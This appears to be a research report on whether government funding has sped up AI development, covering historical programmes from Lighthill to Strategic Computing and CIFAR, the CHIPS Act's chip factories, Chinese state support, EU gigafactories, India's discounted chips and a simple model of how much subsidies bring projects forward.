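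AI research seems to have kept growing worldwide. The AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, an American society, had 1,241 members in 1973 and about 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership is a crude measure, since it counts anyone who is interested. The best-funded American laboratories may well have suffered in those years. In 1973 Congress barred ARPA from funding research without direct military relevance, but it did so because of the Vietnam War rather than the Lighthill report.

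The British cuts therefore probably delayed some projects in Edinburgh, but there is little sign that they delayed AI elsewhere. By 1984, Japan had prompted the British government to spend again, on a large national computing programme called Alvey.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build a new kind of computer for AI. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the cost at ¥54.15 billion ($416.54 million) and the staff at about 100 young engineers. They came from Japanese electronics companies and worked together at a central institute, ICOT.

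The project relied on logic programming, in which the programmer writes facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. For example, given a family tree and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can list everyone's grandparents without instructions for each step. ICOT designed special machines to draw many such inferences in parallel.

Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems (FGCS) project built working machines. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) praised the enormous gains from parallel processing and the use of logic as a single framework for both machines and software. But the project produced no commercial success. In *Japan's technology policy*, Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) consider it unfair to criticise the project for this, because its stated goal was basic research for the international community, not industrial competitiveness.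 By that standard, the project hastened AI only if later developers built on its research. Today's leading models learn from huge amounts of data instead of following written rules, and they run on chips descended from graphics processors. Logic programming has other uses, but the project's direct effect on the pace of modern AI looks close to zero.

Japan's Fifth Generation project had a much larger indirect effect than direct effect, because it frightened other governments into spending. The European research programme ESPRIT, which began in 1984 partly in response, cost $5.6 billion, about 13 times as much as the Japanese project. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, argues that the main effect outside Japan was on how governments organised research. Before then, European companies and universities had very little contact, even within one country.

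A subsidy meant to help a country catch up can leave it further behind if rivals respond with larger subsidies. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, judge that the American lead over Japan in AI and software engineering grew during the decade. They partly credit the American programme their book describes, but also think Japan chose the wrong approach.

### The Strategic Computing Initiative

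The American programme ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost $1,000,417,775.68, according to accounts that Roland obtained through a freedom of information request. DARPA commissioned the history but withdrew its support before the authors finished, so they had unusual access without having to please their sponsor.

DARPA wanted machines that could see, hear, speak and reason. Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, drew it as a pyramid. Better chips would allow faster computers, which would run better AI software, which would make military applications possible. Kahn wanted to fund the lower layers and see which applications emerged. His director, Robert Cooper, believed Congress would pay only for specific products with dates, so DARPA promised a self-driving vehicle for the army, an electronic assistant for air force pilots and battle-management software for the navy.

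| Part of the programme | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Self-driving vehicle | DARPA cancelled it, though Carnegie Mellon continued with its own research vehicles |
| Pilot's assistant | DARPA cancelled it after getting some useful components |
| Battle management | The navy got two working planning systems |
| Expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists) | Custom-built programs worked, but researchers never produced the general-purpose version in the plan |
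| Computer vision | Researchers found no reliable general method |
| Speech recognition | It met or exceeded its goals, and in 1989 one system recognised 1,000 words from any speaker with 94 per cent accuracy |
| Parallel computers | Two machines set speed records in 1991 but were very hard to program |

Parallel computers offer the clearest case that government funding sped up development. DARPA paid the start-up Thinking Machines to develop its Connection Machine, then bought the computers and gave them to researchers. The company filed for bankruptcy in 1994, a year after DARPA dismissed the official who had championed it. It depended so heavily on DARPA that it would probably have built its machines later without the agency, if at all. But some of the gain may have come at the expense of other designs. In 1993 Congress's auditors found that DARPA had made no major purchases of new machines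 from rivals of Thinking Machines and Intel, its two favoured suppliers.

Extra funding helped software much less. Roland and Shiman conclude that planners can coordinate a project like the Apollo spacecraft when its components exist or are within reach, but that Strategic Computing needed components nobody had yet invented. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of their book, similarly suggests that many of the goals were premature. This explanation is plausible but relies a little too much on hindsight. DARPA also changed managers often, tried at least eight ways of running the programme and lost funding to budget cuts in 1986 and 1987. A steadier programme might have achieved more, though probably not general-purpose machine intelligence by 1993.

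The self-driving project gives some idea of what would have happened without DARPA's advanced computers. DARPA had expected them to run the vehicle's software, but when Carnegie Mellon put its third research vehicle on the road, it used a laptop from outside the programme. Ordinary commercial progress had provided enough computing power, so DARPA's computers cannot have sped up that vehicle's development by much.

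The most durable result may have come from speech recognition. A programme manager, Charles Wayne, set up a standard library of recorded speech, and research groups met every year to test their systems on the same samples. AI developers still use shared tests to measure progress. No single company had much reason to pay for a test that would mainly help its competitors, so public money probably made a difference.

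The programme may also have done some harm. A later article in Communications of the ACM describes a government-funded bubble in expert systems during the 1980s, followed by a two-decade slump in AI. If the disappointment made funders and students avoid other kinds of AI, the subsidies sped up work on expert systems but slowed work on the alternatives. In hindsight, the most important alternative was neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strength of many simple connections. Interest in them revived briefly in the late 1980s but faded again before Strategic Computing ended.

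### Did CIFAR hasten deep learning?

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), funded by governments and private donors, supported neural networks when few others would. Geoffrey Hinton has said that he moved to Canada in 1987 partly because CIFAR offered him a fellowship. In 2004 he and several colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, persuaded the institute to start a programme on neural computation, which Hinton led for ten years. Yann LeCun was also an early member, and he, Hinton and Bengio later shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

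The dates fit the claim that CIFAR hastened deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. In 2006 Hinton and two co-authors published a fast way to train such networks, and Bengio's group published a related method the same year. CIFAR lists both papers among the programme's achievements. LeCun has credited the institute with creating a community for researchers whom the rest of the field treated as outcasts.

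However, most of this testimony comes from the institute and the people it funded, and the three men also had other support. LeCun developed his handwriting-recognition network at AT&T's Bell Labs, a private laboratory where Bengio also spent time, according to the University of Toronto's *A.M. Turing Award given to Hinton*. LeCun had earlier worked in Hinton's Toronto laboratory, so the two knew each other before the 2004 programme. The 1987 fellowship seems to have changed where Hinton worked more than whether he worked on neural networks.

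Deep learning needed data and fast chips as well as ideas. In 2012, Hinton's group won an image-recognition contest with a network trained on 1.2 million labelled pictures using two graphics chips. Ten years earlier, researchers had neither a comparable set of pictures nor chips that fast. Even if CIFAR had doubled the number of people working on neural networks in 1990, much of the benefit would not have come until both were available.

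The programme probably brought some of this research forward, perhaps by allowing the 2006 papers to appear sooner. A claim that it saved several years would need evidence that its members would otherwise have given up or worked in isolation. The case is famous because it succeeded. Japan's support for logic programming was an equally bold bet on a single approach, and an estimate of the value of such bets should include both.

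### A well-identified effect of research grants

All of these histories lack a comparison group. Sabrina Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, had one because the US Department of Energy ranks small firms that apply for research grants and funds those above a cut-off. She could therefore compare firms just above and just below the line, as one of the studies of Chinese technology grants did. In its simplest form, this method, called regression discontinuity, fits the equation

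Y = α + τD + f(r) + ε,

where Y is a result such as the number of patents, r is the firm's rank relative to the cut-off, and D is 1 for firms that won and 0 for the others. The smooth function f(r) allows for better-ranked firms doing better anyway, ε covers everything else, and τ is the effect of winning. An earlier version, Howell (2014), describes data on 7,436 firms and $884 million of awards.

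The first-stage grants, of about $150,000, roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital, an increase of nine percentage points. At that rate, it takes about 11 grants, or $1.7 million, to get one more firm funded by venture capital. The grants also raised a firm's patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, by at least 30 per cent, and improved revenue and survival. The second-stage grants, of about $1 million, had almost no measurable effect, as Howell reports in NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*. Nearly 40 per cent of first-stage winners did not apply for them.

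As with the Chinese grants, the result seems to depend on the comparison group. An earlier study of the same federal grant scheme, described in slides from the National Academies, compared 367 winners across several agencies with 90 rejected applicants. It found no effect on employment and concluded that the grants had displaced private research spending. Officials presumably chose firms that already looked stronger, and those firms might have found private money anyway.

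Howell's results are convincing for small energy firms but a poor guide to frontier AI. The effects were larger for firms short of money, while today's frontier developers raise enormous sums from private investors. At the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed, a first-stage grant would have paid for less than 3 per cent of V3's final training run. As with the Chinese patents after the 2007 export rule, the gains do not show that a technology arrived earlier, and some may have been offset by losses at other firms.

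The older AI programmes are a poor guide to the effects of funding cuts today. When Lighthill wrote his report, a single public funder could decide whether a leading laboratory kept its staff. A researcher who loses a grant now can join a company with far more compute than any university, so a similar cut would delay a frontier model only if private hiring did not make up for it. A regression-discontinuity design cannot solve this problem, because no agency ranks dozens of nearly identical frontier developers and funds only those above a cutoff.

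## The CHIPS Act: US subsidies for chip factories

In the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, Congress provided $39 billion to help companies build chip factories in the United States, compared with about $1 billion over ten years for the Strategic Computing Initiative, before adjusting for inflation. The American share of the world's chipmaking capacity had fallen from about 37 per cent in 1990 to 10 per cent in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). A chip shortage during the pandemic had also alarmed politicians of both parties. Congress mainly wanted a secure supply of chips, and the generative AI boom had not yet begun, so any effect on the pace of AI would be a side effect.

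### Grants, loans and a tax credit

Companies apply to the Department of Commerce for a share of the $39 billion, which it awards as grants and loans. A company normally receives its grant in instalments as it completes agreed stages of the project. The Act also created a tax credit that companies do not have to compete for. It let a company that built a factory for chips or chipmaking equipment claim back 25 per cent of its investment. In July 2025 Congress raised the credit to 35 per cent, starting at the end of that year, for projects that begin construction by the end of 2026. The credit is usually worth more than the grant. Samsung's grant, for example, covers 12.8 per cent of its planned investment in Texas.

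According to *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, the Commerce Department had awarded about $31.7 billion in grants to 24 companies by mid-July 2026. The grants cover 49 projects, 33 of which involve making chips. By April, the department had paid out only $13.1 billion, 60 per cent of it to Intel.

Intel got its money early because the government changed the terms in August 2025, agreeing to release $8.9 billion, most of it from Intel's CHIPS grant, in return for 9.9 per cent of the company. The Commerce Department dropped the construction and production targets Intel had not yet met, and it now counts all six of Intel's funded projects as complete because the company has spent enough on them. Intel's Ohio factory, one of the sites in the original award, is not due to open until 2030. The grant may have helped keep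 Intel making chips, but it no longer requires the company to finish any particular factory.

The Act also set aside $11 billion for research. The Commerce Department has spent about 5 per cent of that money and cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion of it. The Government Accountability Office estimates that at least two years of planning were lost when the planned national research centre was reorganised.

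### Which factories are running

Two new advanced factories in Maricopa County, Arizona, have reached high-volume production. TSMC's did so in the fourth quarter of 2024 and Intel's in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to Wu and Liu's *Where the CHIPS Fall*. Many of the other large projects are late.

| Project | Original start of production | Revised start |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, second Arizona factory | 2026 | 2028, later brought forward to 2027 |
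| Samsung, Texas | 2024 | 2025, as announced in December 2023 |
| Intel, Ohio | 2026 | 2030 |
| Micron, New York (memory) | 2028 | Third quarter of 2030 |
| Amkor, Arizona (packaging) | 2027 | 2028 |

The companies blamed shortages of skilled workers, weak demand from customers, environmental reviews and slow federal funding. The Commerce Department did not announce its first final award until September 2024, 25 months after the Act became law. A subsidy can delay a project at first, because a company that expects a grant has a reason to wait for it.

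At least one of the factories has made AI chips. Nvidia announced in October 2025 that TSMC had produced the first wafer of Blackwell AI chips in Arizona. It is less clear how many AI chips the funded factories have made since then, because the Congressional Research Service does not list them.

A finished wafer still needs packaging, which joins the logic dies to high-bandwidth memory. TSMC did its most advanced packaging in Taiwan, so the first Blackwell dies from Arizona had to go there before anyone could use them. TSMC and Intel plan two advanced packaging plants in Maricopa County, and Amkor's nearby plant should open in 2028. Until one of these is running, most AI chips from Arizona will probably still go to Asia for packaging.

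### TSMC's Arizona plant and the models it could affect

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2020 | TSMC announces its first Arizona factory |
| April 2021 | Construction begins |
| August 2022 | The CHIPS Act becomes law |
| December 2022 | TSMC announces a second factory |
| April 2024 | TSMC and Commerce sign a preliminary agreement |
| November 2024 | Commerce announces the final award of $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans |
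| Fourth quarter of 2024 | The first factory starts volume production |
| 2027 | Planned start of mass production at the second factory |

The first factory took about four and a half years from announcement to volume production. It started production just over two years after the Act passed only because TSMC had begun building it 16 months before the Act. The final award came in the same quarter as volume production, so TSMC paid for the factory while waiting for the grant.

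Models usually come out one to two and a half years after the chips to train them are bought, so the first models trained on chips from Arizona could have come out between late 2025 and mid-2027. Counting from the Blackwell wafer of October 2025, the range is October 2026 to April 2028. The Act therefore cannot have supplied chips for training GPT-4, DeepSeek V3 or GPT-5 (August 2025). It could have affected how finished models were run somewhat earlier, since running them requires only installed chips.

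Even these dates overstate how soon the Act could affect AI development, because they are based on a factory that TSMC had started before the Act passed. The Act is more likely to have influenced the second factory, which TSMC announced four months after the Act passed. If mass production starts there in 2027, the first models trained on its chips should appear between 2028 and the middle of 2030.

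### Would the companies have built anyway?

TSMC announced its first Arizona factory a month before two senators introduced the bill that first proposed $52 billion for the chip industry. The prospect of subsidies could still have influenced the decision. Federal officials were already negotiating with chipmakers in those years, according to Wu and Liu, and TSMC may well have expected some help.

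Other companies openly waited for the money. Local media reported in January 2022 that GlobalFoundries would not submit construction plans for a new factory in New York until the Act passed. In January 2024 TSMC delayed its second factory, citing uncertainty about the subsidy as one reason, but it was negotiating its award at the time and so had an interest in saying the money mattered. TSMC later brought the factory forward, citing demand for AI chips.

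In March 2025 TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona to $165 billion without getting a larger grant. The Act's tax credit may have encouraged the expansion, but so may the threat of tariffs, which President Trump described that week as a better way to get factories built. It is therefore hard to say how much of the new investment is due to the Act.

The evidence on ordinary local incentives is better. Bartik (2018), in *"But For" Percentages for Economic Development Incentives*, reviewed 34 estimates from 30 studies of tax breaks and grants that American states and cities offer to companies. He concluded that a typical incentive determines the location of between 2 and 25 per cent of the companies that receive it, and that the rest would have made a similar decision without it. He also warned that many of the studies overestimate this share.

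This share has a large effect on what an additional factory costs the government. Bown and Wang (2024) put the price of a new chip factory at about $20 billion. If the whole investment qualifies for the 35 per cent credit, the subsidy is $7 billion. When the subsidy decides a share p of the factories that receive it, the public cost of each additional one is

cost = $7 billion / p.

If 25 per cent of subsidised factories would not have been built otherwise, the government subsidises four factories to get one more, at a cost of $28 billion. If the share is 2 per cent, it subsidises fifty, at a cost of $350 billion. In both cases it would be cheaper to buy a factory outright. The subsidy for each additional factory costs less than the factory itself only if the share is above 35 per cent, the rate of the credit.

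The share of projects that the CHIPS Act decided is probably higher than Bartik's range. The Upjohn Institute's *How effective are local economic development incentives?* says his results apply to incentives of typical size, and few cities offer to pay a third of the cost of a $20 billion factory. If the Act decided half of the projects, each additional factory would cost $14 billion, but nobody has measured this share. For most of the money, Commerce did not formally test whether a project needed the subsidy. According to GAO, officials had to consider this only in the funding round for materials and equipment, not in the round that paid for the chip factories.

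### Evaluations of the Act

The most thorough evaluation so far measures jobs, because employment data appear sooner than data on individual factories. *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act* (Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen, 2025) uses difference-in-differences to compare 149 counties that already had chip facilities with other high-tech counties, and estimates a gain of 110 chip jobs per county. It uses the same method to compare the 83 counties that had chip factories with those that had only other chip facilities, such as design offices, and estimates a gain of 180 per county. These estimates imply a gain of about 15,000 to 16,000 chip jobs nationwide.

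Nearly all of the increase came between June 2021, when the Senate passed an earlier version of the bill, and August 2022, when the Act became law. Erten and colleagues argue that companies hired because they expected the subsidy. Chipmakers' share prices give this some support, since they rose unusually fast on 19 May 2021, the day after the Senate majority leader filed the earlier bill. In an interview for Columbia SIPA's *Faculty Spotlight*, Verhoogen said the results show that companies are not simply getting money for something they would have done anyway.

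That conclusion seems too strong. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, an economist who commented on the study, pointed out that the comparison counties had almost no chip jobs, never more than 3,000 in total. Their chip employment could hardly change, so subtracting the change made almost no difference, and the estimate is close to a simple before-and-after comparison. He found that chip employment grew faster than employment in similar industries, but it also grew in Germany at about the same time, at least after he removed jumps caused by reclassifying companies. The worldwide chip shortage could explain both increases. Erten and colleagues reply that the shortage began months before the hiring and that Canada saw no comparable growth. They also found a smaller increase when they compared counties that later received awards with counties that did not.

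Pinelopi Goldberg, who also commented on the study, noted that the national increase in chip jobs had almost entirely disappeared by February 2025, partly because of layoffs at Intel.

Wu and Liu studied only Maricopa County, where TSMC and Intel plan to invest about $300 billion through the 2030s. They compared it with a weighted mix of similar counties and estimated that the projects added about 9,700 construction jobs and 7,100 supplier jobs. They found no measurable change in chip manufacturing jobs, because Intel's cuts offset TSMC's hiring. The federal grants come to about $550,000 per job, or nearly $1 million with the tax credit.

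However, job numbers are a poor measure of chip output. Chipmaking needs six times as much investment per worker as the average for manufacturing, so a factory can add a lot of chips without adding many workers. TSMC's factory makes chips that Arizona did not make before, even though the county has no more chip workers than expected.

Investment data would be more useful, but they do not isolate the Act's effect. Real investment in American factory buildings rose from $70 billion a year in mid-2021 to almost $150 billion in mid-2024. These figures cover all manufacturing, including factories that benefited from clean-energy subsidies in the same period. Erten and colleagues also added up the capital spending that chip companies reported to regulators, which rose in 2021 and 2022 and was roughly flat in the two years after the Act. Companies may have invested early because they expected the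 subsidy, or they may have been responding to the chip shortage and stopped increasing their spending when it ended.

### Moving production or adding to it

Chodorow-Reich suggested another explanation for the hiring data. The shortage may have forced chipmakers to expand somewhere, and the promise of subsidies may have led them to choose the United States. The Act would then have added factories in the United States without increasing the world total. Bartik's estimates have the same limit, since a company attracted to one state by a tax break might otherwise have built in another.

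The CHIPS Act speeds up AI development worldwide only to the extent that it increases the world's output of chips. Suppose factories that exist because of the Act make chips equal to 5 per cent of the world's AI compute. If none of these chips would have existed otherwise and compute triples every year, the world reaches each level of compute ln(1.05)/ln(3) years earlier, or about 16 days. If three quarters of the production would have taken place in Taiwan anyway, the gain is four days. If methods also improve 6-fold a year, the world reaches each level of capability about six days earlier in the first case and less than two days earlier in the second.

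Moving production to the United States can even slow AI development slightly. Factories take longer to build there than in Taiwan, so a company that chooses Arizona may get its chips later. Extra dies also don't help AI developers if packaging or memory is the bottleneck. As long as Arizona's dies go to Taiwan for packaging, they compete with Taiwanese dies for the same packaging lines. But Arizona's factories can help AI developers even if they don't make AI chips. If TSMC makes phone chips there, it can use the capacity this frees in Taiwan to make chips for Nvidia.

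Subsidies could have a larger effect over time through learning by doing, which NBER's *A Global Perspective on Industrial Policy and the Semiconductor Industry* describes as a traditional economic argument for them. Chipmakers reduce defects as they gain experience, so extra production now makes later production cheaper. If this experience stayed in one place, moving production away from Taiwan would waste some of it.

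In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024) compared government support for the chip industry across countries. They found that this support had played an important part in the industry's development, and that China's subsidies were not exceptional for the size of its market. In a 2026 version of the paper, Goldberg and colleagues report that knowledge spreads across borders, which they attribute to technology transfers and to customers and suppliers who work with chipmakers in several countries. Companies can choose whether to share this knowledge.

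TSMC's Arizona factory fits this finding. Goldberg (2024) noted that it was reportedly on track to meet its 2025 production targets, although sceptics had expected it to struggle without Taiwan's accumulated experience. If knowledge moves this easily within a company, little experience is lost when a factory moves, and extra production in one country can improve the company's factories in others. How much a subsidy adds to world output is still unknown, and Goldberg and colleagues leave simulating subsidies to future research.

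Where chips are made would matter much more if a war or blockade cut off Taiwan. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI compute and expects to have 300 a year later. If all the new chips were to come from Taiwan and supply stopped, the total would stay at 100. If Arizona made 5 per cent of the new chips, the total would reach 110. This protection is modest, but it would grow as more factories opened, and it would exist even if the Act had not raised world output beforehand. It would also require packaging outside Taiwan, because dies that have to be packaged there are of little use in a blockade. Amkor's packaging plant may therefore add more protection than another die factory would.

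## Public and private money for AI developers

Subsidies for chip factories reach AI developers only through the supply of chips. Governments also support developers directly, by giving them data, buying their shares or paying for some of their computing time. If this support affects the pace of AI development, some models should exist, or have come out sooner, because of it. The best studies come from China, but they cover facial recognition and start-ups in general, not frontier models.

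### Police data for facial-recognition firms

Facial-recognition software learns from huge numbers of images, and the Chinese police have far more of them than any company. A company that wins a police contract can use the surveillance video, or algorithms trained on it, in products for shops and other private customers. But the contract also takes up engineers who could have worked on those products. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) measured which effect was larger.

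They identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms and matched them to government contracts from 2013 to 2019. A police contract counted as data-rich if the area had more surveillance cameras per resident than the median. The first police contract was data-rich for 387 firms and data-scarce for 532. For firm i in half-year t, the number of commercial products registered so far is

y(i,t) = b(k) + c(k) × D(i) + f(i) + a(t) + ε,

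where k is the number of half-years since the firm's first contract, and D(i) is 1 if that contract was data-rich and 0 if it was data-scarce. The term f(i) is a fixed level for each firm, a(t) covers whatever affected all firms in that half-year, and ε is the rest. The coefficient c(k) is then the extra output that came with a data-rich contract.

After three years, the firms had produced about 1.9 extra commercial products, an increase of 20.2 per cent on their earlier level. They also produced 2.9 more products for government, so the public work did not crowd out the commercial work. The commercial estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval of about 0.8 to 2.9 products, and at 18 months the difference was still too small to distinguish from zero.

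The coefficients also give a rough measure of pace. Firms with data-scarce contracts had added 5.8 commercial products after three years, net of the industry trend. Firms with data-rich contracts reached that number about seven months sooner, after about 2.4 years.

The evidence that the data caused this is fairly convincing. The two groups had followed similar trends before their contracts, and the result barely changed when Beraja and colleagues adjusted for the firms' age, funding and earlier output. But both groups had paid government contracts, so the comparison does not measure any benefit from the money. It also counts products without measuring how capable they were. Developers of frontier language models train them largely on text, and probably no government has text as valuable to these developers as police video is to a facial-recognition firm.

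### State venture capital in China

By mid-2023 China had 1,863 government venture funds with $912 billion of capital, according to Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*. Most of this money passes through other funds, so the researchers traced it through up to four layers of shareholdings. They found that $184 billion had gone to 9,623 AI firms since 2000. However, they counted any company as an AI firm if its registration mentioned a term such as "big data", "robotics" or "automation", and 1.4 million Chinese companies qualified. Frontier developers can only have received a small part of the $184 billion.

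Before the investment, firms that attracted private venture capital had produced three times as much software as those that attracted government funds. Afterwards, the government-backed firms' software output grew faster, rising by about 500 per cent by the end of 2023. This may be partly because they started from a lower base. For example, a firm that goes from 2 products to 12 grows by 500 per cent, while one that goes from 6 to 30 grows by 400 per cent, despite adding more than twice as many products.

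The government invested first in about 71 per cent of the 4,115 firms that had both government and private investors. Private investors were more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen the firm directly, especially if the firm had produced little software. Beraja and colleagues think private investors treat the government's choice as a useful signal. If so, a small state investment could bring forward a much larger private one.

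The order of the investments does not establish that government money attracts private money, because government funds may invest at an earlier stage or pick firms that private investors were about to back. The study has no cut-off like the one Howell used for American energy grants. Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* notes that it is unclear whether the innovation justifies the cost.

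Z.ai is the closest case to a test of whether state investment helps frontier AI developers. Reuters reported in March 2025 that the company, then called Zhipu, had raised more than 1 billion yuan (about $140 million) from investors including state funds in Hangzhou. But Alibaba and Tencent had already invested in Z.ai, and DeepSeek became China's best-known developer with funding from a hedge fund. State money may have helped Z.ai keep up, but Chinese developers do not seem to have needed it to reach the frontier.

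### Europe's AI factories and gigafactories

The European Union has a network of 19 "AI factories", public computing centres for researchers and companies, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. The most powerful has about 25,000 advanced processors. If these are roughly as fast as DeepSeek's H800s, the whole centre could in theory pre-train V3 in less than five days, but many scientific projects share Europe's public machines.

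EuroLLM-9B, a language model for European languages, came out in December 2024, the same month as V3. Its developers say they trained it on 4 trillion tokens with 400 H100s at MareNostrum 5, a public supercomputer in Barcelona. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, training took about 2.2 × 10²³ operations, about a fifteenth as many as V3's pre-training. The EU has since paid for more AI capacity there. EuroHPC JU, the body that buys the EU's supercomputers, valued the upgrade at about €129 million and asked for bids by September 2025.

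The planned gigafactories are much larger. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* describes up to four sites that would each grow from 25,000 processors to at least 75,000, and up to three that would each grow from at least 40,000 to at least 100,000. If companies build all seven to full size, Europe will gain at least 600,000 processors.

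The EU has no AI gigafactories so far. The European Commission announced the plan for them in February 2025, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. It once expected to choose the sites by the end of that year, but it did not invite bids until July 2026. The first deadline was 12 November. By 22 October nobody had submitted a bid, according to sources cited in Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026), and the deadline moved to 3 December. In early November the deadline for the smaller sites moved again, to 4 February 2027, while the deadline for the larger sites stayed at 3 December, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

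National governments caused at least part of the delay. EuroHPC JU says they needed time to complete their budget procedures and commit their money. The planned public contribution has also fallen from €20 billion to €10 billion, according to Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita*. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) puts the amount committed at about €1 billion, the most the EU itself would pay for the first phase of all seven sites.

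Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said she had expected four or five gigafactory proposals and received 77, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). One bidder, České Radiokomunikace, is already building the largest data centre in the Czech Republic and would expand it into a gigafactory if it wins. The gigafactory funding could be responsible only for the expansion, because the company started the data centre without it.

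In November 2026 Virkkunen hoped the projects would start within a year. Each site has up to 18 months after signing its contract to begin operating, so the first could open as late as spring 2029. Developing a model takes another 6 to 18 months, so the first models from a gigafactory opening then would arrive between late 2029 and late 2030.

### India's discounted chips

India's programme has moved faster because it rents chips that private cloud companies supply. In 2024 the government planned to make 10,000 available, and the companies had supplied more than 45,000 by June 2026, according to Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*. The whole programme, which also funds models and data, costs a little over $1 billion.

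Use of the chips looks less impressive. ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports that the government had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects by August 2026, enough to train V3 about three times or run 45,000 chips for nine days. The total may leave out the largest model developers. Still, Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that the suppliers will probably sell capacity abroad. Either foreign customers pay more, or Indian developers do not need all the chips.

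The best-documented model from the programme is Sarvam 105B, which has 105 billion parameters. The start-up Sarvam trained it from scratch with a 40 per cent discount on chips and released it in February 2026. The government paid the cloud companies rather than Sarvam, according to Business Today's *Sarvam AI targets global inference players with Token Factory*.

The Indian government plans to take 1 to 2 per cent of Sarvam in return for the support, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. The deal is tied to a $300 million funding round that values the company at $1.5 billion, so the stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million. If the discount was worth about the same, the government contributed at most a tenth as much as the round's investors.

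Sarvam 105B was not a frontier model. One of Sarvam's founders compares an improved version with small, cheap "Flash-Lite" models. In NDTV's *No Misuse Of IndiaAI Support By Sarvam AI*, S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's technology ministry, says that the company's frontier model will come later. EKA-1, another model from the programme, has 26 billion parameters and was trained on 7.5 trillion tokens. It came roughly two years after V3, but even if it uses every parameter for every token, its pre-training took only about a third as much compute.

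The discount has probably enabled or sped up some Indian models. But Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, argue that the number of supported companies and the amount of computing power are weak evidence of whether India is building an AI industry. This is a fair point, since a subsidised model might replace one that the same engineers would have built with other chips.

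### British and American research computing

In November 2023, the British government announced £225 million for Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that opened fully in July 2025. It has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, more than twice the number of chips DeepSeek used to train V3. In the United States, a federal task force proposed a National AI Research Resource in January 2023, at a cost of $2.6 billion over six years. A year later the government began a pilot that relied mostly on computing time contributed by agencies and companies.

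| Programme | Planned | Available in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories | Up to 7 sites with at least 600,000 processors | None |
| EU AI factories | 19 sites | About 25,000 processors at the largest |
| India's discounted chips | 10,000 chips | More than 45,000 chips in June |
| Isambard-AI (UK) | 5,448 chips | 5,448 chips |
| National AI Research Resource (US) | $2.6 billion over six years | A pilot |

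Isambard-AI and the American pilot mainly give academics computing time that they could not otherwise afford. This probably speeds up a lot of research, including safety research, and some of that research may later improve frontier models, though neither programme was designed to train them.

### Private investors and Gulf funds

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77 per cent more than in 2025, according to a count by Tom's Hardware after the first quarter. Fortune reported in July that Amazon had raised its plan to about $220 billion, and SiliconANGLE reported that Alphabet had raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion. Not all of this is for AI, but the four companies planned to spend the equivalent of the EU's €10 billion about every six days.

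In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking to raise at least $30 billion, more than twice the public money for all seven gigafactories. A leading American developer that lost a public grant of a few hundred million dollars could almost certainly replace it.

Some of the funding for frontier AI developers comes from governments, through the sovereign wealth funds of the Gulf states. MGX, a state-backed investment company from Abu Dhabi, was one of four initial shareholders in Stargate, the data-centre project OpenAI announced in January 2025. The Qatar Investment Authority was among the investors in Anthropic's $13 billion funding round that September.

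Gulf funds may be the strongest example of government money affecting frontier projects. In July 2025 Wired published an internal message from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, telling staff that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without Gulf money. The message is useful evidence because he was defending an unpopular decision to his own employees, though that also gave him a reason to stress the need. Two months later Qatar was only one of about twenty named investors, so Anthropic could probably have raised most of the money without it. Unlike a subsidy, Gulf money comes on commercial terms, so other investors have the same reason to provide it.

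### How much sooner a subsidised project can arrive

Suppose investors will back a project once its expected revenue reaches its cost. The ratio of revenue to cost is below 1 today and grows r-fold a year as demand for AI rises. If a government pays a share s of the cost, investors can go ahead when the ratio reaches 1 − s. The project then starts

d = ln(1/(1 − s)) / ln(r)

years sooner. The table shows this in months.

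| Share of the cost the government pays | Ratio grows 1.5-fold a year | Ratio doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 10 per cent | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| One third | 12.0 | 7.0 |
| 40 per cent | 15.1 | 8.8 |

These gains apply only to projects that investors would not back yet. If the ratio is already above 1, the project goes ahead immediately with or without the subsidy, and d is zero. Most projects of the leading American developers in 2026 are in this second group.

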